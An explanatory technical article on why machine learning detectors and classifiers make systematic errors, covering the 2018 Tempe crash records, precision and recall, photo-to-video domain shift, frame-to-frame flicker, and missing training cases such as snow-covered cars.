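# Why machine learning models repeat the same mistakes: training on photographs and running on video, missing training cases, noisy inputs, and automatic checks

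## What makes an error systematic

A systematic error is a mistake that a machine learning model makes repeatedly, under circumstances that a person can describe and therefore predict. For example, an object detector, a model that finds cars or people in camera images, may miss snow-covered cars every winter morning but find nearly all cars in July. Systematic errors matter most where other software acts on the model's output before anyone has looked at it, as in automated driving.

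### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with its own experimental driving system, which could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the system's records to reconstruct the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. From 5.2 seconds on, the system used lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, to classify her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

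| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Standing still and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
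| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, on a collision course |

The predicted path changed with the class because the software combined the usual goal of an object of that class (a vehicle in a lane continues along it) with the object's earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using those positions, as though the object had only just appeared. An object classed as "other" also had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's path. The software therefore treated a woman walking across the road from left to right as a series of new objects, some stationary and some travelling along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system then delayed braking for one second,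 as Uber had designed it to do for fear of false alarms.

The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their speed and direction that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians from one moment to the next. The NTSB gives three reasons for the wrong predicted path: the system never identified the woman as a pedestrian, it dropped her history each time it changed her class, and it could not assign anyone the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. In one sentence of the report, the NTSB also blames the missing crosswalk for the misclassification. That is harder to follow, since the rules described in the report govern the predicted path and not the class.

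These circumstances were foreseeable. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and the NTSB listed such crossings among the risks Uber should have anticipated. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal for a pedestrian. In Uber's own simulation, a later version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

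The NTSB put other causes of the crash first. It named the human operator, who was looking at her phone instead of the road, as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors. An error rate also can't be calculated from a single crash. But the Tempe records do show, second by second, how an unstable classification passed into the software that depended on it.

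### How a detector works and how its accuracy is measured

Most of the evidence on repeated errors comes from detectors that work on camera images. A detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. To train one, people draw boxes around the objects in many thousands of images and label each box with a class. The training program repeatedly runs the model on these images, measures how much its boxes and classes differ from the human labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. In deployment, those numbers normally stay fixed, and the images have no human labels to compare against.

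The user of a detector chooses a threshold and discards every box that scores below it. With a threshold of 0.5, a car whose box scores 0.52 in one image and 0.48 in the next is detected in the first and missed in the second, although the scores differ by only 0.04. A detector can also give a high score to a wrong box.

Evaluators usually judge a model's box by its overlap with the drawn one. Overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset sideways by 2 pixels, they share 80 square pixels and cover 120, so their overlap is 0.67. A shift of 5 pixels reduces it to 50/150, or 0.33. In many evaluations, a box of the right class counts as correct if its overlap with the drawn box is at least 0.5, and a second box on the same car counts as an error.

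This matching gives two rates. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the objects that it finds. Suppose a set of images contains 100 cars and the detector returns 90 boxes, 81 of which match a car. Precision is then 90% and recall is 81%. A higher threshold might leave 60 boxes, 58 of them right, which would raise precision to 97% and lower recall to 58%.

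Because the threshold trades one rate against the other, researchers usually report a figure that covers all thresholds. They lower the threshold step by step and plot precision against recall. The area under the curve is the average precision for one class, and the mean over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP. Small differences in mAP matter. For a sense of scale, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) note in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* that doubling the depth of a widely used detector, which also doubled the computation it needed, raised its mAP on a standard set of photographs by 1.7 points. But mAP pools all the test images, regardless of the weather or the state of the cars in them, so a detector can score well while failing badly in one kind of scene.

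### Comparing error rates

A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a property that someone can describe, such as cars covered in snow or X-rays taken from the side. An error is systematic when the error rate on a slice is much higher than on the rest. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, write the condition for medical images as

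e(class y, with the attribute) ≫ e(class y, without the attribute),

where e is the error rate. Both sides concern the same true class y. Without that restriction, a property that happens to go with a difficult class would look like a cause of error itself. The sign ≫ means "much greater than" and fixes no number. In their own experiments Liu and colleagues asked for a gap of at least 10 percentage points in accuracy before they counted a planted failure as valid.

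To define a detector's error rate, we have to specify which errors it counts. For missed cars, the rate is calculated over real cars, so the error rate on snow-covered cars is one minus the recall on them. A box drawn around empty road corresponds to no real car, so a slice of such errors has to be defined by a property of the scene or the box, such as "boxes on wet asphalt at night".

Errors are scattered rather than systematic when no describable property makes them more likely. For example, a detector may miss 5% of all cars but find others much like them. Such errors do less harm when a system gets several looks at the same object. If the misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing a car three times in a row is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. At a miss rate of 60%, the same calculation gives 22%, and the true chance is probably higher because whatever hides the car in one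 frame is usually still there in the next.

A systematic error on a rare slice barely changes the overall error rate. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 labelled cars (0.5%) belong to the slice, and that the detector misses 60% of those and 5% of the rest. It then misses 300 cars in the slice and 4,975 elsewhere, an overall miss rate of 5.3%. If the slice were no harder than the rest, the rate would be 5.0%. A test set of 2,000 cars could not reliably show this difference, because only about ten of the cars would come from the slice and chance alone moves the measured rate by about half a percentage point in either direction.

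The average also holds only for the mix of cases in the test set. After heavy snowfall, half of the parked cars in a street may belong to the slice. The detector then misses 32.5% of all the parked cars, even though its error rates inside and outside the slice have not changed.

Searching for slices carries the opposite risk of finding a pattern where there is none. If a detector misses 5% of cars at random, there is about a 7.5% chance that it will miss three or more of any 20 cars that share some property, an error rate of at least 15%. Someone who tries a hundred unrelated properties on groups of that size should therefore expect seven or eight apparent slices with at least three times the average error, purely by chance. Automatic methods for finding slices have the same problem. *CB-SLICE* (2026) acknowledges that some of the groups such a search finds reflect noisy failures, and ranks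 groups by how much their members share the same wrong answer and how closely they resemble one another, with a penalty for very small groups. *GH-ESD* (2025) instead used experts to build a benchmark. It pooled the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model (one that outlines objects pixel by pixel), and the experts then proposed what the failures had in common. Neither safeguard replaces measuring the error rate again on new examples with the same property.

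### Three causes on one winter road

A detector trained on photographs and connected to a roadside camera in January may miss the same parked car for any of three reasons.

The detector may have been trained on a different kind of image from those it now processes. People choose the moment and framing of a photograph, while a roadside camera records whatever passes, often as a small, blurred image that is compressed for storage. This difference between the distributions of the training data and the data the detector is used on is called domain shift. It affects ordinary cars on clear days too. One symptom is flicker, where a car's box vanishes and returns within a few frames.

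The car may also be covered in snow. The image is sharp, but the snow hides the car's roof, windows and colour. This is a missing case because the training set has no snow-covered cars. Even a detector trained on video from the same camera would have this gap if all of that video was shot in summer.

Snowflakes in the air or on the lens may cover parts of a clean, ordinary car, of a type that appears thousands of times in the training set. The input is then noisy, meaning that something between the car and the model has degraded the picture. The resulting error can be systematic even though every snowflake falls differently, because "while it is snowing" is a describable circumstance and the error rate may rise whenever it snows.

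These three causes of systematic error overlap. A missing case is statistically a difference in distribution, since snow-covered cars, for example, appear in use but never in training. The same is true of falling snow if every training image shows clear air. One could also call video a missing case for a detector trained only on photographs. The three names indicate where to look first: the source of the images, the things in them, or the path from the scene to the sensor. Of the three, only noisy input can destroy information. If a snowflake on the lens hides the whole car, a larger training set will not recover the lost information.

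The list comes from one sentence in the introduction to the paper by Kang and colleagues. They give examples for domain shift (still images versus video) and incomplete training data (snow-covered cars), but not for noisy inputs. They introduce the list with "including", so it may not be complete. The sentence motivates their proposal, the model assertion, which is a short function that flags likely errors in a model's output. They tested such functions on television news, traffic video, driving data and heart recordings, and measured how often the flags were correct and how much retraining on the flagged data helped. None of those experiments sorted errors by cause. The method didn't require it, because people can specify a model's errors without knowing the root causes, as Kang and colleagues said in their conference talk. They also cite the Tempe crash, through NTSB's *Vehicle Automation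 Report*, as a case involving similar errors, but don't say which of the three causes might apply.

Researchers in other fields divide the causes differently. Liu and colleagues planted three kinds of failure in classifiers of chest X-rays: a rare case with too few training examples, wrong labels in the training data, and a spurious correlation, in which a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the answer. To create the spurious correlation, they arranged the training images so that tubes and other devices appeared mostly in patients without a collapsed lung, which encourages a classifier to treat a tube as evidence that the lung has not collapsed. Only the rare case has a clear counterpart in Kang and colleagues' list.

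## Why detectors trained on photographs fail on video

Detectors trained on photographs have two separate problems with video. They are less accurate on average than detectors trained on video, because video frames differ from photographs in sharpness and in what they show. Their output also changes between frames that look the same to a person. Training on video raises average accuracy, but much of the instability remains.

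### Four differences between photographs and video frames

Kalogeiton, Ferrari and Schmid (2015), in *Analysing domain shift factors between videos and images for object detection*, studied what causes the loss of average accuracy. They compared a standard set of photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007, with frames from YouTube videos, using ten classes of moving objects such as cars, horses and trains. They cut both training sets to 3,907 objects, with matching numbers in each class, so that neither had a size advantage. Then they trained detectors on each set and tested each detector on both photographs and video.

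The experiment used two kinds of detector. The older one, the deformable part model (DPM), compares an image with a template of the whole object and with movable templates of its parts. The newer one, R-CNN, picks out candidate regions, uses a neural network to compute features for each, and passes the features to a simple classifier. Only the classifier learned from the experiment's photographs or video frames. The network had already learned its features from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

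Kalogeiton and colleagues measured each difference between photographs and video, changed the training sets until they matched in that respect, and retrained the detectors. They kept each change in place when they made the next. They tracked the gap in mAP between the detector trained on the same medium as the test set and the one trained on the other medium.

Researchers at the time often had programs draw the boxes on video, because a program can use motion to separate an object from its background. Kalogeiton and colleagues first checked the accuracy of two such programs. Only 24.0% of the older program's boxes, and 54.3% of the newer program's, had an overlap above 0.5 with the hand-drawn box. An R-CNN trained on video with the older program's boxes scored 27.3 points lower on photographs than one trained on photographs. Hand-drawn boxes reduced this gap to 18.5 points. For DPM, the gap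 fell from 15.7 to 11.8 points. Kalogeiton and colleagues had expected perfect boxes to close much more of the gap.

Video frames are also repetitive. A car waiting at a traffic light, for example, looks almost the same in hundreds of them. Kalogeiton and colleagues manually grouped training samples that showed the same object under very similar viewing conditions. The 4,306 available video samples formed only 2,201 groups, so 51% were unique, compared with 97% of the photographs. For cars in video, the share was 34%.

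To make the sets equally varied, they kept one sample from each group and cut the photographs to the same number. The detectors trained on video lost almost no accuracy, even though they lost over 40% of their training samples. The detectors trained on photographs got worse because the samples they lost were nearly all different. For R-CNN, the gap between the two detectors therefore narrowed from 18.5 to 15.0 points on photographs and widened from 3.6 to 5.7 points on video.

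Kalogeiton and colleagues next tested image quality. They measured gradient energy, which is how strongly the brightness changes from pixel to pixel inside an object's box. It averaged 4.4 in the photographs and 3.2 in the video frames, which suffer from compression, motion blur and weak contrast. They then blurred the training photographs until the averages matched, using either an even blur in all directions or a horizontal smear, about eight pixels long on average, like the one a panning camera produces. In tests on photographs, the even blur reduced the R-CNN gap from 15.0 to 8.1 points and the smear reduced it to 6.3. In tests on video, the even blur changed little, and the smear widened the gap from 5.7 to 8.4 points.

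Finally, the two sets show different things. Horses jump over hurdles in the photographs and run free in the countryside in the videos, and YouTube users film their pets on skateboards. Kalogeiton and colleagues call this the distribution of aspects, which covers viewpoints, poses, subtypes and the ways in which other things hide an object. They reduced R-CNN's features to two dimensions, estimated how densely the samples of each set fill that space, and compared the densities with a symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence:

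d(A, B) = Σ [ f_A ln(f_A / f_B) + f_B ln(f_B / f_A) ].

Here f_A and f_B are the estimated densities of the photographs and the video frames. The first term evaluates both densities at the photographs, and the second evaluates them at the video frames. If the densities are the same everywhere, d is zero. The divergence between the two training sets averaged 5.25 over the classes, compared with 1.24 between the training and test photographs. To match the sets, the researchers repeatedly picked the photograph and the video frame that were closest together, and stopped when the divergence of the chosen samples passed 0.1. This left 551 samples from each set, or about 55 per class. The R-CNN gap fell to 2.0 points on photographs and 1.5 on video. They didn't repeat this step for DPM, because its movable parts make distances between samples hard to define.

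| Training sets, after each step | R-CNN gap on photographs (trained on photographs minus trained on video) | R-CNN gap on video (trained on video minus trained on photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic boxes on video | 27.3 | Not given |
| Hand-drawn boxes on both | 18.5 | 3.6 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 15.0 | 5.7 |
| Photographs blurred horizontally | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| Poses and scenes matched | 2.0 | 1.5 |

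Object size and cropping, two likely causes of the failure, made no difference. Objects filled 26% of the image on average in the photographs and 25% in the video frames, and the edge of the image cut off about a third of the objects in both. The YouTube videos came from people who pointed a camera at something, much as photographers do, so these similarities may not hold for a fixed roadside camera, where most cars appear small.

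### What the gaps mean for a detector in use

The right-hand column of the table applies to a detector trained on photographs and run on road video. When both the photographs and the video had hand-drawn boxes, the disadvantage of training on photographs was 3.6 points for R-CNN and 5.9 for DPM. The much larger figure of 27.3 points comes from the opposite case, a detector trained on video with poor automatic boxes and tested on photographs.

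The R-CNN figure may understate the problem, because even the version "trained on video" used features learned from photographs. A network trained on video from the start might have beaten the photograph-trained version by more. The gap was larger for DPM, which doesn't use learned features of this kind, but the two detectors differ in too many other ways to be sure that the features are the reason.

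The shrinking gaps can also be mistaken for improvements. When the detectors were tested on photographs, only the better boxes made the weaker one, trained on video, more accurate. Each later step narrowed the gap because the detector trained on photographs got worse while the one trained on video stayed about the same. When they were tested on video, the later steps didn't help the detector trained on photographs either. Removing photographs and blurring them each made it less accurate, and the final matching step left its accuracy unchanged while the detector trained on video got worse.

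That last result is the best clue to why photograph-trained detectors do worse on video. The detector trained on video lost most of its advantage when it could no longer learn from poses and scenes absent from the photographs, so its lead seems to have come mainly from having seen the kinds of things that appear in the test videos. Blur is a weaker explanation for the poor results on video, since training on photographs as blurry as the video frames brought no gain. But artificial blur only roughly imitates real motion blur, and the underlying features still came from sharp photographs.

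The size of each step also depends on the order of the steps, and the researchers tried only one order. They repeated the analysis with R-CNN on a second pair of datasets, from the 2015 ImageNet competition, this time starting from hand-drawn boxes. In these datasets, 96.6% of the photographs and 61.6% of the video samples were unique, and the final gap was below 1.5 points on both tests. But removing duplicates no longer changed the gap on photographs, because enough photographs were left to train a good detector, and blur mattered more because the videos were blurrier.

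These results suggest that it is better to add video to a training set of photographs by taking a few frames from each of many videos. Hundreds of frames from one shot cost a lot to label and add almost nothing.

### Different answers on near-identical frames

Accuracy averaged over separate frames doesn't show whether a detector finds the same cars in each frame. If it finds 95 of 100 cars in every frame, it may miss the same five throughout or a different five each time. *Understanding Image2Video Domain Shift in Food Segmentation* (2026) makes this criticism of how models trained on single pictures of food are evaluated on video. The usual accuracy measure treats every frame as independent, but counting apples requires recognizing each apple as the same one from frame to frame.

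In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) tested stability directly. Most of their models were classifiers, which assign a class to the whole image and draw no boxes. They picked one random frame from each video, the anchor, and took up to ten frames on either side of it, roughly 0.3 seconds in each direction. Neighbouring frames can differ a lot when the camera or the object moves fast, so four trained annotators compared every neighbour with its anchor. The annotators rejected pairs with significant motion, a changed background or a change in blur, and pairs in which a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. They reviewed disputed pairs together and kept only those that a majority found similar. This left 3,139 sets with 57,897 similar frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB.

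They then scored each model on the worst frame in each set:

worst-frame accuracy = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ max L(f(b), yᵢ), with the maximum taken over all frames b in set i.

N is the number of sets, yᵢ is the correct class for set i, and f(b) is the model's answer for frame b. The loss L is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A single wrong frame makes the maximum 1, so a set counts as correct only if the model is right on every frame in it.

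| Classifier | ImageNet-Vid, anchor frame | ImageNet-Vid, worst frame | YouTube-BB, anchor frame | YouTube-BB, worst frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on photographs | 67.5% | 52.5% | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| The same, with noise augmentation | 68.8% | 53.2% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video | 80.8% | 65.7% | 91.4% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video | 84.8% | 70.2% | 92.9% | 84.7% |

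ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, got the anchor right in 67.5% of the ImageNet-Vid sets, but got every frame right in only 52.5%. So in 15% of the sets, it recognised the object in the anchor but failed on at least one frame that people judged similar. These make up 22% of the sets whose anchor it got right.

Accuracy on the worst frame can never exceed accuracy on the anchor, so some drop is inevitable, but the drop from 67.5% to 52.5% is surprisingly small compared with what independent errors would cause. The typical set has an anchor and 20 neighbours. If the model had an independent 67.5% chance of being right on each frame, it would get all 21 right with probability 0.675²¹, or about 0.03%. It actually got every frame right in 52.5% of the sets, so errors cluster strongly. If the anchors are typical of their sets, 32.5% of all frames were wrong, and all of these were in the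 47.5% of sets with at least one error. On average, about two thirds of the frames in those sets were wrong, so most errors persisted across frames rather than coming and going.

Detectors lost a similar amount. Shankar and colleagues replaced each anchor with the similar frame on which the detector did worst, then calculated mAP on those frames. Two versions of Faster R-CNN dropped from 62.8 to 48.8 and from 63.1 to 50.6, and a third detector, R-FCN, dropped from 79.4 to 63.7, so the losses ranged from 12.5 to 15.7 points. When the researchers ignored the class and scored only the position of the boxes, the losses were still 10.6 to 12.4 points, so the detectors were misplacing boxes as well as misclassifying objects.

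All three detectors had trained on video from ImageNet-Vid, so their instability can't come simply from a lack of video in training. Classifiers also remained unstable after training on video. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new data, raised ResNet-50's anchor accuracy on ImageNet-Vid by 13 points, but the drop to the worst frame stayed at about 15 points. On YouTube-BB, the drop shrank from 13.2 to 9.4 points. Fine-tuned models were also right far more often on the worst frames. But ordinary fine-tuning scores each frame separately and doesn't penalize different answers on neighbouring frames, which may be why so much of the instability remained.

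Shankar and colleagues also tested whether video compression caused the errors. If damaged frames were the cause, training on artificially degraded photographs should have helped. They tried several models, each trained with one type of degradation, such as blur, sensor noise or heavy compression, and the drops remained about as large as before. They also removed frames by compression type. Removing I-frames, which don't depend on other frames, made almost no difference. Removing the frames that store only changes from earlier ones reduced the drop for the fine-tuned ResNet-152 from 14.6 to 10.2 points, but left only 415 of the 1,109 ImageNet-Vid sets. They concluded that differences in frame quality due to compression were not a significant cause.

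A less strict measure shows a much smaller drop in accuracy. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, took frames that a model had classified correctly and checked how often it was also right a fixed time away. By Shankar and colleagues' account, the best classifiers lost only about 3% over 0.3 seconds. The two results are compatible. Suppose there are ten videos with ten later frames each, and the model makes one error per video, always at a different position. It is then right on nine of the ten videos at any one position, but no video is free of errors. The worst-frame measure suits software that acts on every frame, while the less strict one is enough for software that checks a frame only occasionally.

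Larger and more varied training data later improved average accuracy. CLIP, a classifier trained on captioned images from the internet, can recognise classes from their names without further training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) compared it with classifiers trained on ImageNet, using seven datasets that differ from ImageNet, including the two video sets from Shankar and colleagues. CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these datasets. For the video sets, though, the paper averaged the anchor and worst-frame accuracies, so this result can't show whether CLIP was more stable or just right more often. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirms the gain on such natural differences but generally finds none on its other robustness tests.

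### How a score crossing the threshold produces flicker

Flicker often begins when an object's score drops slightly, from just above the threshold to just below it, like the earlier car that scored 0.52 in one image and 0.48 in the next. *COVTrack++* (2026), which proposes a method for tracking many kinds of object, describes such drops between consecutive frames that look almost the same. The score may fall when something partly covers the object, or when the light, motion blur or object's size changes, according to *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small devices.

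Suppose a car's score varies from frame to frame in a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.06. A threshold of 0.50 is 1.67 standard deviations below the average, so the detector loses the car in about 5% of frames. It would lose a second car, with the same variation around an average of 0.70, only about once in 2,300 frames. Flicker therefore mostly affects objects that score close to the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would make the first car flicker far less, but the detector would also accept wrong boxes that score between 0.40 and 0.50. Cars that average about 0.40, which the detector used to miss in nearly every frame, would start to flicker.

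At 30 frames per second, a car that stays in view for ten seconds appears in 300 frames. If the detector has a 95% probability of finding the car in each frame, it misses the car 300 × 0.05 = 15 times on average. If the misses are independent, most gaps last only one frame. The probability of a detection, a miss and another detection in a row is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.5%. This sequence could start at any of 298 frames, so we should expect about 13 one-frame gaps, compared with 0.7 two-frame gaps. On a screen, the box around the car would disappear and reappear more than once a second.

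Real misses, as noted earlier, are rarely independent. To see the effect, keep the overall miss rate at 5% and change only the chance that one miss follows another. Ignoring the two ends of the clip, the expected numbers for one car are:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Missed frames | Separate gaps | One-frame gaps | Average gap, in frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 15 | 14 | 13 | 1.05 |
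| 50% | 15 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 2 |
| 80% | 15 | 3 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 15 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 20 |

Recall is 95% in every row, but the misses affect other software very differently. In the first row, they would hardly affect a program that remembers the car for a few frames. In the last row, the average gap lasts two thirds of a second, and a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers more than nine metres in that time. Short gaps are also the easiest to spot automatically, and the flicker check described later under model assertions is designed to find them. Long gaps are harder to spot because they look more like an object that has left.

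The clustering in Shankar and colleagues' sets suggests that the lower rows of the table above are closer to reality, at least for classifiers. *Following the Flow* (2026) offers some evidence from detection. It tests detectors of small objects on event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames, and reports the longest unbroken run of misses for each object as a share of the time the object is present. The older methods it compares found objects in short bursts, with frequent stretches of poor detection in between. Event cameras differ from ordinary video in many ways, so the exact pattern may not carry over, but the longest run of misses is useful for any detector because it distinguishes the rows of the table.

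A detector scored only on consistency can score higher when it gets worse. *PTC-IoU* (Geng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimates the quality of detections on video without labels, so that a small device can send doubtful frames to a stronger model. Part of the estimate divides the confidence that two consecutive frames share by the total confidence in both, counting the shared part once. In the paper's example, a detector finds two cars with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, then only the first car with a score of 0.7. The result is 0.7 / (1.7 + 0.7 − 0.7), or 0.41. If the detector had missed the second car in both frames, the result would be 0.7 / (0.9 + 0.7 − 0.7), or 0.78, almost twice as high despite the extra miss. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that persistent errors can score highly.

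Tracking software can also make a brief flicker in the detector's output last longer. Some trackers delete an object after one missed frame, then wait for several new detections before reporting it again. *Albireo* points out that one miss can therefore remove an object from the output for several frames.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The worst-frame results are from 2019 and use old models. Newer models still give unstable output on video, although the recent studies use different tasks and measures. Jamwal (2026), in *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion*, examined drone footage with segmentation models, which assign a label such as "road" or "tree" to every pixel. He took 20 frames from each scene and counted how many pixels changed label from one sampled frame to the next.

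In one scene, the share ranged from 15.7% to 29.5%. It was lowest for SegEarth-OV, a model made for aerial images that accepts a list of class names, and 25.4% for SegFormer, another segmentation model. It was highest for Segment Anything, which outlines objects without naming them, combined with a simple rule that assigned labels by outline size. That rule may have caused much of the instability, so the comparison between SegEarth-OV and SegFormer is more informative.

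As a drone moves, the same pixel shows a different piece of ground, so some labels should change. Jamwal corrected for this by using the recorded distances and camera positions to follow each point on the ground from one frame to the next. Over five scenes, the average share of changed labels for SegEarth-OV fell only from 30.3% to 26.2%, so camera motion explains a small part of the change. However, the sampled frames are not adjacent in the video, and cars can move or disappear behind a building between them, so the 26.2% can't be compared directly with flicker at 30 frames per second.

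Jamwal also divided the scenes into cubes 20 centimetres wide and collected all the labels that SegEarth-OV gave each cube. On average, 95.7% of the evidence for a cube supported a single label. But with the labels simplified to three classes, about 58% of the cubes appeared in only one frame, where perfect agreement is guaranteed. Among the cubes seen more than once, agreement was about 87%. When Jamwal sampled 80 frames instead of 20 in two of the scenes, overall agreement fell from 98.1% to 94.0%, mainly because more cubes had a second observation that could differ from the first. Any measure of stability can be inflated in this way if most objects appear only briefly. Agreement also does not imply accuracy, since a model may repeat the same wrong label. Jamwal could not test accuracy over time because only one frame in the sequences had matching human labels.

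Most of the recent evidence on detectors concerns average accuracy. *PTC-IoU* reports results for two versions of Faster R-CNN that were trained on COCO, a large collection of photographs, and applied to video without further training. The stronger version reached an average precision of 0.75 for vehicles filmed from the roadside, but only 0.34 for vehicles filmed from the air. The lighter version, meant for small devices, scored 0.64 and 0.12. A detection counted as correct only if its overlap with the labelled box was at least 0.7, which is stricter than usual. Geng and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on video, so we can't tell how much of the lower accuracy on aerial video is due to domain shift and how much to the small size of the vehicles.

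There is little evidence on flicker, partly because of how developers test detectors. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of a widely used family of fast detectors, notes that most YOLO benchmarks still consist of single images, even though many applications run on continuous video. It also warns that frame-by-frame detection can be unstable when objects are blurred, partly hidden or partly outside the picture.

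Outside object detection, performance can drop far more between photographs and video than the few points that Kalogeiton and colleagues found. *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) tested 12 programs that detect fake images on frames from fake videos. Ten did worse on the frames than on photographs, and one fell from 92.2% to 55.4% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. But the fake videos probably come from different generators than the fake photographs, so part of the drop may be due to unfamiliar kinds of forgery rather than the change to video.

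### Models that receive several frames at once

A detector that processes one frame at a time has no record that a car was there a moment ago. Giving it several frames helps up to a point. In *Lightweight Multi-Frame Integration for Robust YOLO Object Detection in Videos* (2025), a YOLO detector given three adjacent frames scored 4.4 points of mAP higher on crowds of pedestrians than one given a single frame. Using seven frames added another 1.4 points, but using nine lowered the score below that of the three-frame version. Frames from further back show people in other places, and may hurt detection more than they help. These scores are again averages, so they don't show how much of the gain came from less flicker.

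Vision-language models, which take images or video with a question and answer in words, usually receive several frames too, but they often fail to use the order of the frames. *What's the Catch?* (2026) tested this by swapping two consecutive frames or replacing one frame with random noise. The models reliably noticed the noise but were generally near chance at noticing the swap, while people did almost perfectly on both. *INFACT* (2026) took questions that depend on frame order and that the model had answered correctly, then shuffled or reversed the video's frames. Several open models didn't change any of their answers to questions of fact, so they scored 0 for sensitivity to order. Scores varied widely between models, with Qwen3VL-8B at 0.34 and Gemini3-flash at 0.72.

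*How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) reports that going from one frame to three or four improved performance by 31.5%, but further frames brought no more improvement. Frames taken close together were near-duplicates and added little, as in the training sets of Kalogeiton and colleagues.

*Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) asked vision-language models to estimate the speed of the car carrying the camera, which is hard to judge from a single picture. In three versions of the task, the best models had average errors of 10.5, 10.2 and 10.6 km/h. Always guessing the median speed of the test set gave errors of 11.7, 10.5 and 10.7 km/h. In the third version, which asked for the speed three seconds later, assuming that the car would keep its true current speed gave an error of 4.1 km/h. Extra frames did not consistently help. When the researchers asked about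 the same scene both in categories and in km/h, 18.4% of the answers from one frame contradicted each other outright, for example "stopped" and at least 18 km/h. With five frames, the share was 15.6%.

Part of the difficulty may lie in how such models represent time. They calculate a match score for each pair of items, such as a word in the question and a patch of a frame, and the score determines how much influence one has on the other. Many models mark an item's position by rotating the numbers that describe it, at several fixed speeds. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, show that under simplifying assumptions the match score for two items separated by a time Δ is approximately

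content match × m(Δ), where m(Δ) = (1/n) Σ cos(ωᵢΔ).

The n values of ωᵢ are the rotation speeds. Because m is an average of cosines, it rises and falls from frame to frame. An important frame that falls in a dip receives less weight than a less relevant neighbour, and a small change in frame rate or starting point can move it into or out of the dip. Sun and colleagues reduced these fluctuations by applying slightly different time shifts in different parts of the model and combining the results. This improved results consistently across nine benchmarks without retraining, with the largest gains when the model received few frames per second.

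## Missing training cases: the example of snow-covered cars

Kang and colleagues give snow-covered cars as an example of a missing training case. This is one of the few such cases for which researchers have collected real images and measured the errors.

### Why a missing case leads to repeated errors

Training reduces a model's average loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. If we divide the training data into groups, such as clean cars, wet cars and snow-covered cars, the average loss is

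L(θ) = Σ p_g L_g(θ), summed over all groups g.

θ stands for the model's internal numbers, p_g is the group's share of the training examples, and L_g is the average loss within the group. Each training step uses the slope of this sum to adjust θ. A group with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum or its slope, so the model's errors on that group have no effect on training.

Having very few snow-covered cars in the training set has nearly the same effect as having none. Suppose they make up 0.5% of the examples, and a change to the model would lower their average loss by 1 but raise the average loss on all other cars by 0.01. The average loss over all examples would then change by −0.005 + 0.00995 = +0.00495, so training would tend to avoid the change. Counting each snow-covered car ten times would reverse this result, but weighting only works if the training set contains some snow-covered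 cars.

Training leaves the model's error on snow-covered cars uncorrected, and the error itself comes from the cues the model uses. A detector trained on clean cars can use whatever separates them from the background, such as the outline, the dark windows, the wheels and the contrast between the paint and the road. Snow can hide all of these at once. Since the model's parameters stay fixed in deployment, the next covered car gets a low score for the same reason.

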